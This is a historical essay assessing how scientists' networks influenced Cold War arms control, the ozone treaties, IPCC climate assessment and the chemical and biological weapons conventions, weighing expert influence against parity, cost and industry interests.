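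The surviving Soviet evidence is also hard to interpret. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista worked in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He remarked that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (interview notes, Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). He found one document particularly valuable, a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. But Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty was signed, to justify continued government support for the group, so he had good reason to claim some credit. The report is better evidence of what he thought would persuade officials than of what had persuaded them.

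The main rival explanations are strategic parity and cost. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it could accept limits without making itself permanently inferior. Parity helps explain why it was willing to negotiate then, but is a weaker explanation of why it agreed to leave most of its cities undefended. A government that still thought as Kosygin did in 1967 would have asked for limits on offensive missiles alone.

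Cost is harder to separate from the influence of experts. Missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could often defeat them more cheaply by adding warheads. Scientists made this argument, but a finance minister who cared nothing for theories of deterrence could have reached the same conclusion, and might have wanted a treaty to avoid paying for more missiles to overcome American defences. Adler's account of where the idea came from fits the sequence of events well, but it is less clear that Soviet leaders signed because they had come to believe it.

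### Getting through to the Soviet leadership

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista follows the efforts of scientists' networks under Khrushchev, Leonid Brezhnev and Mikhail Gorbachev, and concludes that the networks had an important effect on Soviet arms control policy. He disagrees with the many observers who thought that the networks had a negligible effect on the Cold War and that the Reagan administration deserved sole credit for ending it. The Physics Today reviewer found his argument powerful, and noted that American and Soviet officials were inclined to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs".

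His explanation depends on how the two countries were governed. A handful of people decided Soviet security policy, so an outsider had few ways to reach them and they could easily shut him out. But a scientist who did persuade the leader faced few further obstacles, because no independent legislature or press could stop the policy. The United States had many more people to approach, but also many more who could block a proposal. If this is right, scientists should have changed Soviet policy rarely but quickly, and American policy more slowly.

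The seismic monitoring project of 1986 is a good test, because the same group of scientists was trying to influence both governments. Three of them, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. Their account starts in the early 1980s, when Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, and Roald Sagdeev, who directed a space research institute, discussed arms control with senior American physicists. In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space. In response, Velikhov formed a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked American colleagues by letter whether they still opposed such defences. Frank von Hippel, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, and its director replied that they did, and the two groups began to visit each other.

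By then Velikhov had advised the Soviet leadership on missile defence. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited him to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he became a close adviser after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. On 6 August that year, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev first planned to halt tests until the end of the year, but extended the moratorium through 1986. Reagan was not interested in joining it.

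Two months after the moratorium began, Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and proposed that scientists set up their own privately funded laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was independently working on a similar plan. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Cochran proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the two countries' test sites. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, and then signed an agreement. On 9 July American and Soviet seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

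The seismologists chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes, which helped with the problem that had divided the experts in 1959. On one day in 1979, for example, a Norwegian array had recorded a distant earthquake at lower frequencies and a Soviet test of only half a kiloton in a high-frequency band. The project's scientists also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. Soviet seismologists were able to visit Nevada two years after the first stations opened.

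Events in Washington moved much more slowly. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986. Winning enough support in the Senate took another six years, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. The law also required the government to start negotiating a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Negotiators completed the treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force.

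The contrast between a weekend in Moscow and six years in Washington is roughly what Evangelista's argument predicts. The project also depended on a single scientist, Velikhov, having access to a single leader. He gained that access through years of official work and an invitation from the party.

The project cannot have caused the Soviet moratorium, which began nine months before Cochran and Velikhov made their agreement, but it may have helped persuade Gorbachev to extend the moratorium. Velikhov could have suggested the original moratorium, but von Hippel and colleagues do not trace the decision to him, and Gorbachev may have chosen him as an adviser because they already agreed. Von Hippel and colleagues say that Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" in the House. That is plausible, since Paine connects the workshop directly to the bill, but a popular movement had already been demanding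 a freeze on nuclear weapons, and about a million people attended its rally in New York in 1982. The US moratorium did not become law until after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The same network later produced a clearer example of an idea reaching an official. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, liked the idea. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, for sale to American power stations. The sales brought in roughly $17 billion. Russia was in a deep economic depression, so its government had an obvious reason to accept Neff's way of earning money from warheads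 it no longer needed.

### Which episode has the strongest evidence?

Of the three main episodes, the monitoring project offers the strongest evidence that a scientists' network produced cooperation between rival states. Scientists proposed it, raised support for it and ran it, and we know when they met and when the Soviet government approved their plan. Soviet officials had long been suspicious of American demands for inspections on Soviet soil, yet they let Americans install seismometers around a secret test site. Neither parity nor cost explains this change. The ABM Treaty was a much larger achievement, but the evidence linking it to Pugwash is weaker, and the evidence linking the test ban to Pugwash is the weakest of the three.

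The account of the monitoring project comes from participants who hope to encourage younger physicists to do similar work. Soviet records of that weekend in May 1986 would help check it. If they showed that Gorbachev's advisers had already been looking for a way to embarrass Reagan over his refusal to stop testing, the scientists would deserve credit for the method but less for the decision to open the site.

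## Why did ozone science shape policy faster than climate science?

Thirteen years after Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, governments agreed to halve their use of the chemicals. Research on greenhouse warming is much older, and since 1988 climate scientists have had a far larger international organisation than ozone scientists ever had. Yet the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases came only in 1997, at Kyoto, and the United States never ratified it. If expert agreement were enough to move governments, climate policy should have been the stronger of the two. Researchers still disagree about how much ozone scientists contributed to the agreement on CFCs.

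### How governments came to ban CFCs

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland worked out that each chlorine atom freed from CFCs could destroy a great many ozone molecules, because chlorine is a catalyst and survives the reaction. This was still a theory, since nobody had measured any ozone loss.

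American companies reacted before their government did. In 1975, Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Other large companies followed. The federal government banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978 (Duke University timeline). European governments rejected this approach, and European manufacturers kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

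Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the controls to other uses of CFCs. By 1983 the Academy's estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

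Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Scientists had expected a slow decline over decades, and they disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible. The public grasped the idea of a hole in the sky more easily. EPA officials began to argue that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. But early in 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, expected a cut of at most 10% to 20% over the next decade (Grundmann 2002, *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*).

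In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to hold their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then to cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. Developing countries had ten extra years. Almost immediately, American research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the ozone hole, which was strong evidence that CFCs were to blame. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. In London in June 1990 governments agreed to faster cuts of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, with a complete phase-out by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries, whose use of CFCs was small but growing fast.

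Science explains the 1990 London decision better than the 1987 Montreal one. By 1990 researchers had traced the ozone hole to chlorine and measured ozone losses over populated regions. Governments at Montreal agreed to a 50% cut in CFCs before researchers had done either.

### The officials in Haas's ozone community

Haas's explanation depends on who belonged to the ozone community and where they worked. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* names fourteen people, ten of them based in the United States. They include university chemists and State Department officials, as well as EPA head Lee Thomas and Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist who ran the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Haas interviewed more than 35 people for *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* and concluded that the community's methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through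 which governments and companies made decisions.

One of the meetings that prepared the Protocol illustrates what capture could mean in practice. The delegates unanimously elected Benedick as chairman, according to UNEP's report of the meeting. This put a member of the community in charge of a discussion that included trade associations for aerosols, foam and frozen food, industries he hoped to regulate.

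Haas thinks scientists mattered most through their influence on the United States and DuPont, because it changed the situation other governments faced. He does not claim that scientists won over each government separately. Once DuPont, the largest producer, accepted limits and the American government demanded them, a reluctant government had to plan for a treaty whether or not its own officials believed the chemistry. The membership list fits this account, since the only members it places in Europe are two scientists, Farman and Paul Crutzen.

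But counting Thomas and Benedick as members of the community makes the claim partly circular. Thomas ran the EPA, so if he belongs to the community, American policy will reflect its views almost by definition. To test the claim, we would need to know what both officials believed before they met the scientists. Thomas was new to his post when he said in 1986 that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. He may well have learned this on the job, but that would not show who he learned it from.

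Britain is a better test, because its government opposed CFC controls at first. In April 1987 it asked the US State Department to restrain American environmentalists who were campaigning in Britain. A British scientific review group then reported on the ozone layer in 1987 and again in 1988. By March 1989 the European Community's twelve members, including Britain, had agreed to ban CFCs. This is roughly the sequence Haas would expect. But by 1988 the British manufacturer ICI had also concluded that the main CFCs would eventually disappear from the market. Its interests were therefore changing at the same time as the science, which weakens the test.

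### Litfin's knowledge brokers

The political scientist Karen Litfin doubted that consensus was what mattered. Her *Ozone discourses* (1994) draws attention to "knowledge brokers", who stand between researchers and policymakers and put findings into a form that governments can use. *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, contrasts this approach with the epistemic community approach. Litfin treats knowledge and power as affecting each other, and sees the framing and interpretation of evidence as central to the negotiations.

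In 1986 and 1987, whether delay seemed justified could depend on which of two reasonable scientific questions people asked. One was how much ozone the world would lose if CFC emissions stayed at their current level. Models predicted very little loss for decades, which made delay look prudent, and DuPont concluded that governments should limit CFCs at existing levels. The other was how far emissions had to fall before chlorine stopped accumulating. The EPA publicised the answer, about 85%, which made delay look reckless.

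Grundmann argues that, strictly speaking, there was no epistemic community in the early years. Many of Rowland's colleagues thought him an extremist for demanding a ban on CFCs in spray cans. In the early 1980s six separate reports on ozone science were circulating, and industry exploited the differences between them. Robert Watson of NASA persuaded the scientists to write a single international assessment, which appeared in 1986. Grundmann accepts that governments used it to justify controls, but thinks public alarm did more to bring the controls about.

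Consensus probably deserves more credit than this, because negotiators who had one assessment, and the agreement on models reached at Würzburg, could spend their time arguing about cuts. But those models had not predicted the ozone hole that had alarmed the public. Litfin's account fits the 1987 decision better than Haas's does, because people's interpretation of the danger had changed more than the evidence scientists agreed on. It is less helpful in explaining why the EPA's framing of the question prevailed over DuPont's, which requires knowing what each side stood to gain.

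### DuPont's substitutes and America's costs

In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. CFCs were not a very good business, because the collapse of the American aerosol market had left too many factories, and prices did not rise after inflation for more than a decade. Substitutes promised higher profits, because they would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were available, so only a government could create a market for the substitutes.

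In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the ozone models assuming that CFC production would rise. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Their managers agreed that production should not grow further, and in September the company announced its support for international limits. In 1988 McFarland was the only industry member of the panel that reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Within a week of the panel's report, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. A company representative told Congress that during that week, nobody had discussed the financial effects.

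Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, since DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years and had less need of such a discussion. They make a good case that profit influenced the company, but profit explains the timing less well. Substitutes would have been just as expensive in the early 1980s, when DuPont stopped funding research on them because it saw no prospect of a market. By 1986 its managers expected regulation, and the ozone hole, the EPA and the company's own scientists had all given them reason to.

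DuPont could respond in this way because it already knew of chemicals that might replace CFCs. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. In his view, accounts in which governments regulate and companies then adapt are incomplete.

Comparing costs and benefits also gave the American government more reason to act on ozone than on climate. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that such comparisons, limited to effects on Americans, drove US decisions on both treaties, and that those decisions determined the treaties' fates. The United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that the cuts agreed at Montreal would have been worth making even if no other country made them. Countries in that position are not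 in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by leaving the effort to others and all end up worse off. For Kyoto, prominent analyses suggested that the United States would lose by complying even if every other country in the treaty did too. Sunstein claims only that Republican and Democratic officials believed these figures, not that the figures were right.

Orszag and Dinan's *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* points out that Britain did the reverse, resisting limits on CFCs and later supporting limits on greenhouse gases. Both governments had access to the same published science in each case, so scientific consensus alone does not easily explain why they swapped sides. Daniel Magraw, in a response published with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that cost–benefit analysis is unreliable and that ozone and climate are less alike than the comparison implies. Both objections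 may be right, but Sunstein's argument is about why officials acted, and officials can act on an unreliable analysis.

Interests and expertise are also harder to separate in the ozone case than in most others. The treaty's main benefit to Americans was better health, chiefly from avoiding extra ultraviolet light, and officials could estimate that benefit only with the scientists' models. A government that knew nothing of chlorine chemistry would have counted no such benefit, and so could not have seen that the treaty was well worth its cost. Climate experts also told governments what to expect, but economists who used their findings concluded that Kyoto was a poor deal for the United States.

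The Montreal Protocol's trade rules also helped. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, so a country could not profit by staying out and selling to members. Sunstein notes that the economist Scott Barrett gives more weight to enforcement and to the risk that pollution moves elsewhere. The trade rules help explain why countries with no ozone scientists of their own joined, but not why the first signatories wanted a treaty.

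### How the IPCC works

Climate scientists issued strong statements at conferences in the mid-1980s, but their link to governments was weak. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe the advisory group set up in 1986 as small, underfunded and arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective. In 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization replaced the group with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments. Its founders copied the single ozone assessment, and Watson was among the scientists who worked on both. People who want an international scientific body for AI often cite the IPCC as a model.

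The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The authors write their chapters and revise them after reviews by other experts and by governments. Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects to any sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, without line-by-line editing.

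Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to the wording. An Anthropology News article on how the reports are produced attributes much of their success to this buy-in from member countries and scientific networks. Even so, accepting the science did not produce a deal at the climate negotiations in The Hague in November 2000. Most delegates accepted that people were warming the planet, but they argued about how far a country could meet its target by planting forests or trading emission permits, and the talks collapsed.

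The unanimity rule also lets any government hold up a sentence it dislikes. The draft summary on limiting climate change included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Delegates in Berlin removed them in 2014, although they stayed in the full report. *Whose Views?*, a commentary from the Canadian policy centre CIPS, argues that wider participation by scholars from the global South, by women and by holders of indigenous knowledge would produce more useful ideas but make consensus impossible. "Impossible" is probably too strong, but a larger range of views would certainly make it harder to agree on each line.

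Grundmann thinks the worst result was that climate scientists became too quiet. Rowland had campaigned openly for a ban on CFCs, but when newspapers obtained an IPCC draft in 1999, the leaders of one working group advised authors to answer questions with "no comment" to protect their reputation for objectivity. Meanwhile, American industry groups were paying sceptical scientists to attack the IPCC's findings. The public heard confident critics and a cautious consensus, and Grundmann thinks this is why Americans never put much pressure on their government.

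Grundmann's own newspaper counts do not fit his argument very well. In the month around the Kyoto conference, the *New York Times* ran 53 items that mentioned both the greenhouse effect and Kyoto, against 50 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and 55 in the *Financial Times*. American readers were getting plenty of coverage, and the Senate had already voted 95–0 against a treaty of this kind. The figures for The Hague fit his argument better, with about 19 climate stories per German news source and one per American source, but he warns that the database covered the countries unevenly and calls his lesson speculative.

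Haas later gave almost the opposite explanation. He came to think that climate science was drawn into politics too early, before the scientists had built a consensus independently of governments. On this view, the IPCC, whose members are governments, gave up some of the independence that makes experts worth listening to. But European and American officials received the same IPCC reports and took different positions on Kyoto, a difference that neither too much caution among the scientists nor too little independence can explain.

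### Which differences mattered?

The two problems differed in several other ways that affected how much expert advice could achieve.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Fewer than six major chemical companies, with DuPont the largest | Many coal, oil and gas companies, none of them dominant |
| Cost of cuts | Small for most users, since CFCs were a minor part of the price of a refrigerator | Large for countries and industries that rely on fossil fuels |
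| Substitutes | Known by the early 1980s, and the CFC makers could sell them | Available for some uses, but mostly a threat to fossil fuel companies |
| Visible harm | A hole over Antarctica and a risk of skin cancer | Gradual warming, with a disputed link to any one storm or heatwave |
| Organised opposition | An industry alliance that accepted limits in 1986 | Industry groups that fought limits throughout the 1990s |
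| Experts' independence | Scientists controlled the wording of their assessments | Governments approve the summaries line by line |

Grundmann warns that a solved problem always looks easy afterwards. CFC manufacturers resisted controls for years, saying that no affordable alternative existed, but alternatives reached the market once governments forced manufacturers to act. He also argues that the size of the climate problem cannot explain American policy, because Europe was making good progress in replacing fossil fuels. This argument is weaker, since he concedes that the fall in British and German emissions came largely from the closure of British coal mines and the collapse of East German industry.

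The structure of industry probably mattered most. DuPont could hope to earn more from replacements for CFCs than from CFCs themselves, and when it changed its position, it altered what its competitors and customers expected. The oil company BP came out in favour of gradual cuts in carbon dioxide in 1997, but this had no similar effect on its industry, partly because no fossil fuel company had DuPont's share of its market. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the costs of limiting climate change fall heavily on particular industries, while the benefits are spread thinly. With CFCs, many users shared the costs and a few large producers stood to gain.

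The size of the cuts also mattered. At Kyoto, industrialised countries promised to reduce emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels, but scientists working with the IPCC had estimated that stabilising the climate would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60%. Montreal's first cuts were also too small to solve the problem, but governments strengthened them three years later, when they had new evidence and manufacturers were preparing to sell alternatives.

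Ozone and climate experts differed less in their independence from governments than it appears, because the ozone panel was also close to governments. Its 1991 assessment drew on 79 scientists from 28 countries, according to UNEP, and its chairmen were Watson, a Briton who worked for NASA, and the American Daniel Albritton. The ozone scientists did not have to negotiate their summary with delegates, which saved time and kept their conclusions sharper. But that freedom would not have made coal as easy to replace as refrigerants. Haas himself had accepted in 1992 that experts may influence the form of a policy, while the distribution of power limits how far states follow their advice.

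### The ozone treaty and the IPCC today

The 2022 international ozone assessment estimated that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, the Montreal Protocol has helped to slow climate change too. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, cites an estimate that it delayed the growth in human-caused warming by seven to twelve years. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, including some of the CFC substitutes that DuPont had been eager to sell. Hydrofluorocarbons do little harm to ozone but trap a great deal of heat.

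The IPCC began its seventh assessment cycle in July 2023. It plans a special report on cities and a report from each of its three working groups. By the end of 2025, governments had met several times without agreeing on when the working group reports should appear. Many countries wanted them ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that this would rush the work and leave scientists from developing countries too little time to contribute. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

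## Have scientists carried cooperation from one danger to another before?

Paul Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland for his work on ozone. By then he had also helped discover that a nuclear war might darken and cool much of the planet. Robert Watson went from ozone to climate and then to biodiversity. Climate negotiators borrowed the structure of the ozone treaties, and scientists who had met to discuss nuclear weapons went on to discuss biological and chemical weapons. In each case the later effort might have happened without the earlier one, though some of the people who doubt that it could have took part in these efforts.

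### Crutzen and nuclear winter

In the early 1970s Crutzen helped set off a dispute about the stratosphere by showing how aircraft emissions could destroy ozone, according to a history from the American Institute of Physics. Later in the decade he studied the smoke from burning tropical forests. In 1981 the environmental journal *Ambio* asked him to write about nuclear war. He was an obvious choice because nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. But he and John Birks of the University of Colorado came to worry more about smoke from burning cities and forests, which they suggested could block much of the sunlight.

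Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated that temperatures over large regions could fall below freezing, even in summer, perhaps for months. Physics Today reported their findings in *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter".

Unlike most people who change fields, Crutzen could keep much of his understanding of cause and effect when he moved from ozone loss to nuclear winter, because both depend on what gases and particles do high in the atmosphere. His knowledge of forest fires probably mattered more here than his reputation.

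Other scientists were already working on related questions. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, recalls that he and his colleagues had calculated how far dust lowered the surface temperature of Mars. They applied the method to volcanic eruptions on Earth, found that the results matched measured temperatures, and then joined Turco to study nuclear war. Physics Today's *Nuclear winter* cites work from 1965 and 1966 by researchers at the Hudson Institute and RAND on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. Someone would very likely have worked out the effect of dust without Crutzen. This is less certain for smoke, because people had studied nuclear war for decades without identifying it as a major effect.

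Soviet scientists soon joined the work. In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow, simulated a nuclear winter with a three-dimensional climate model adapted from an American one. Aleksandrov had earlier worked with climate modellers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Ties from climate research therefore made joint work on nuclear war easier, which is carry-over in the strict sense. Without them, Soviet scientists would probably have studied the problem later and with cruder models. Crutzen also co-wrote an international assessment of the physical effects of nuclear war, published in 1985.

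The effect on governments is much harder to establish. No treaty depended on the nuclear winter models, and by 1986 some American modellers had found that the cooling would be milder than Turco's group first thought. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that the American and Soviet models had been a great stimulus to act, but he was looking back after more than a decade, and his government had other reasons to want fewer missiles, including their cost. Crutzen thought the idea was politically important because it magnified the dangers of nuclear war. It may have done so, but the clearest result was cooperation between scientists.

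### Robert Watson's three panels

Watson moved between dangers more thoroughly than Crutzen, who remained an atmospheric chemist. After organising the international ozone assessments while at NASA, he worked on the IPCC's reports and chaired the panel from 1997 to 2002. He then co-chaired the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large study of the state of the world's ecosystems published in 2005. From 2016 to 2019 he chaired the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments set up in 2012 to do for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate.

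Watson's transferable skill was getting hundreds of scientists to write one report that governments would accept, since little of the chlorine chemistry he knew from ozone work was useful for assessing biodiversity. Lobbyists could have played several separate reports off against each other. Watson also knew many of the officials who would read the report.

None of the panels owed its existence to Watson alone. The IPCC had been running for nine years when he became chairman, and its first chairman, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, had come from climate research. Watson's influence on IPBES is more plausible, because the ecosystem assessment he had co-chaired showed governments what such a body could produce. Even so, ministries that already paid for the IPCC would probably have thought of a similar panel for biodiversity without him. He may have made these bodies better or quicker,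 but nobody has shown that governments needed him to create them.

Watson's time at the IPCC also shows that a reputation from one field can offer little protection in another. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether it could have him replaced. The Bush administration declined to support him for a second term, and in 2002 the panel elected the Indian engineer Rajendra Pachauri instead.

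### What climate negotiators copied from the ozone treaties

Governments dealt with ozone in two steps, first agreeing to a convention that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and then to a protocol that did. They did the same for climate, with the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. This approach lets a government join before it has agreed to any cuts, and keeps it negotiating while the evidence improves.

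The ozone negotiators did not invent this form. A 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution in Europe and North America set no numerical limits, and governments added a protocol on sulphur emissions in 1985. The climate negotiators could have copied that example instead of the ozone treaties. Montreal's success made the form more attractive, but they would probably have used it anyway.

The copy failed mainly at the second step. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, by vote if necessary, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. Governments used this procedure to speed up the cuts in CFCs in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol had no equivalent. Governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets in December 2012, but three-quarters of the members had to ratify them before they could take effect.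 The targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

Kyoto also lacked two features that had made Montreal work: later deadlines for developing countries and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, which was one of the US Senate's main objections. Trade restrictions would have been harder to apply to fossil fuels than to CFCs, because it is fairly easy to stop a shipment of CFCs at a border, but almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped negotiating each other's targets and let each country choose its own.

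They had more success with the assessment panels. The Montreal Protocol has panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of substitutes, and the IPCC's three working groups divide the subject in a similar way. But the ozone treaty's technology panel recruited engineers from companies that made or used CFCs, who could tell negotiators which substitutes worked in a refrigerator or a circuit-board factory. The IPCC instead assesses published research, which is a poor guide to what an engineer could do next year. Oil company engineers on a similar climate panel would also have had much less to gain from finding substitutes.

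### Pugwash turns to chemical and biological weapons

Pugwash, which had brought scientists together over nuclear weapons, paid little attention to chemical and biological weapons until September 1958, when several speakers at a conference in Austria warned about them. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) gives the fullest account of what followed. Perry Robinson, a British chemist who took part in the work from 1968, admits that his conclusions about its influence are tentative.

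In August 1959, 26 people met in the village of Pugwash for the Cold War's first discussion of chemical and biological weapons between scientists from both sides with relevant expertise. The Soviet chemist Mikhail Dubinin told the meeting that about two milligrams of a new kind of nerve agent on the skin would kill a person. Western governments still kept even the chemical identity of these agents secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates for about another twenty years.

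Only eight of the 26 had attended the Austrian conference, so most of the expertise was new to Pugwash. Pugwash contributed its name, its way of working and Cyrus Eaton's money. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization, helped plan the meeting and was still leading Pugwash's work on the subject four decades later.

The nuclear scientists' ideas did not transfer as well as their organisation. In 1962 a Pugwash working group concluded that the procedures then under discussion for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological and chemical ones. Perry Robinson rightly finds this astonishing. Physicists were used to thinking about a bargain between two superpowers, but many countries could make germ weapons in ordinary-looking laboratories. In 1964 Pugwash set up a separate study group on biological warfare, partly to keep physicists from dominating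 the discussion.

The study group met seven times by 1969, with 64 people from 16 countries. It planned trial inspections of biological laboratories in Europe, and the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) then took over the inspections. But by early 1971 the governments negotiating a ban on biological weapons were deciding against any serious means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but makes almost no provision for detecting violations.

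Pugwash's best claim to have influenced the convention involves Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Henry Kissinger. In 1963 Paul Doty, a Harvard colleague who worked on nuclear arms control, suggested that Meselson take a summer post at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Meselson took it and chose to study biological weapons. In May 1967 he and Kissinger were both in the Czechoslovak spa town of Mariánské Lázně for Pugwash meetings. Kissinger was attending one on European security. According to Perry Robinson, Meselson introduced Kissinger there to serious thinking about controlling biological weapons. Kissinger later became President Nixon's national security adviser and the main influence on Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, which made the convention possible.

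Meselson's own recollections make Pugwash look less important. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he calls biological weapons a "slumbering topic" on which no group of government departments was working. His access came largely from Harvard. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser in 1963, had hired him while dean there, and Kissinger was a colleague he could have talked to in Massachusetts. Nixon also had his own reasons to give up the weapons, since he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and was facing criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. It is quite easy to imagine the United States renouncing biological weapons without Meselson, and easier still without Pugwash, though without Meselson it might have happened later because so few people were pressing for it.

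The case for Pugwash is stronger on chemical weapons. From 1974 to 1992 its study group held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries. Members arranged trial inspections at chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention later ran similar trials. The group also studied thiodiglycol, which textile manufacturers used as a solvent and Iraq was buying to make mustard gas. The researchers traced who normally made and bought it, which let them compare ways of detecting diversion to weapons. Perry Robinson says the results affected the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

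The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and, unlike the biological treaty, has an inspectorate. The end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of mustard gas against Iran would probably have produced some treaty without Pugwash. Perry Robinson claims only that the chemical industry might have joined the talks without Pugwash, but more slowly and with more friction. This is plausible because the first four trial inspections came before serious negotiations began in 1984, and company executives had learned from them what a treaty would require. Evidence from the companies' files would be stronger.

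### The Academy's nuclear channel

The US National Academy of Sciences had a more direct link to the Soviet Union. Since 1981 its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) had met a matching committee of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, mainly to discuss nuclear weapons. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and president of Rockefeller University, raised biological weapons at these meetings. He had advised the American government during the negotiation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

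CISAC's private minutes show how biological weapons entered the nuclear talks. In April 1986 the two committees met in Washington to discuss missile cuts and Reagan's plans for defences in space, with biological weapons second on the agenda. According to the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record, Lederberg complained that there was no forum for sharing information about biological weapons, as there was in this group for nuclear and conventional ones. Roald Sagdeev, who chaired the Soviet side, remembered him raising the problem almost two years earlier. Lederberg expected a special subgroup to meet, and it met in Moscow that October.

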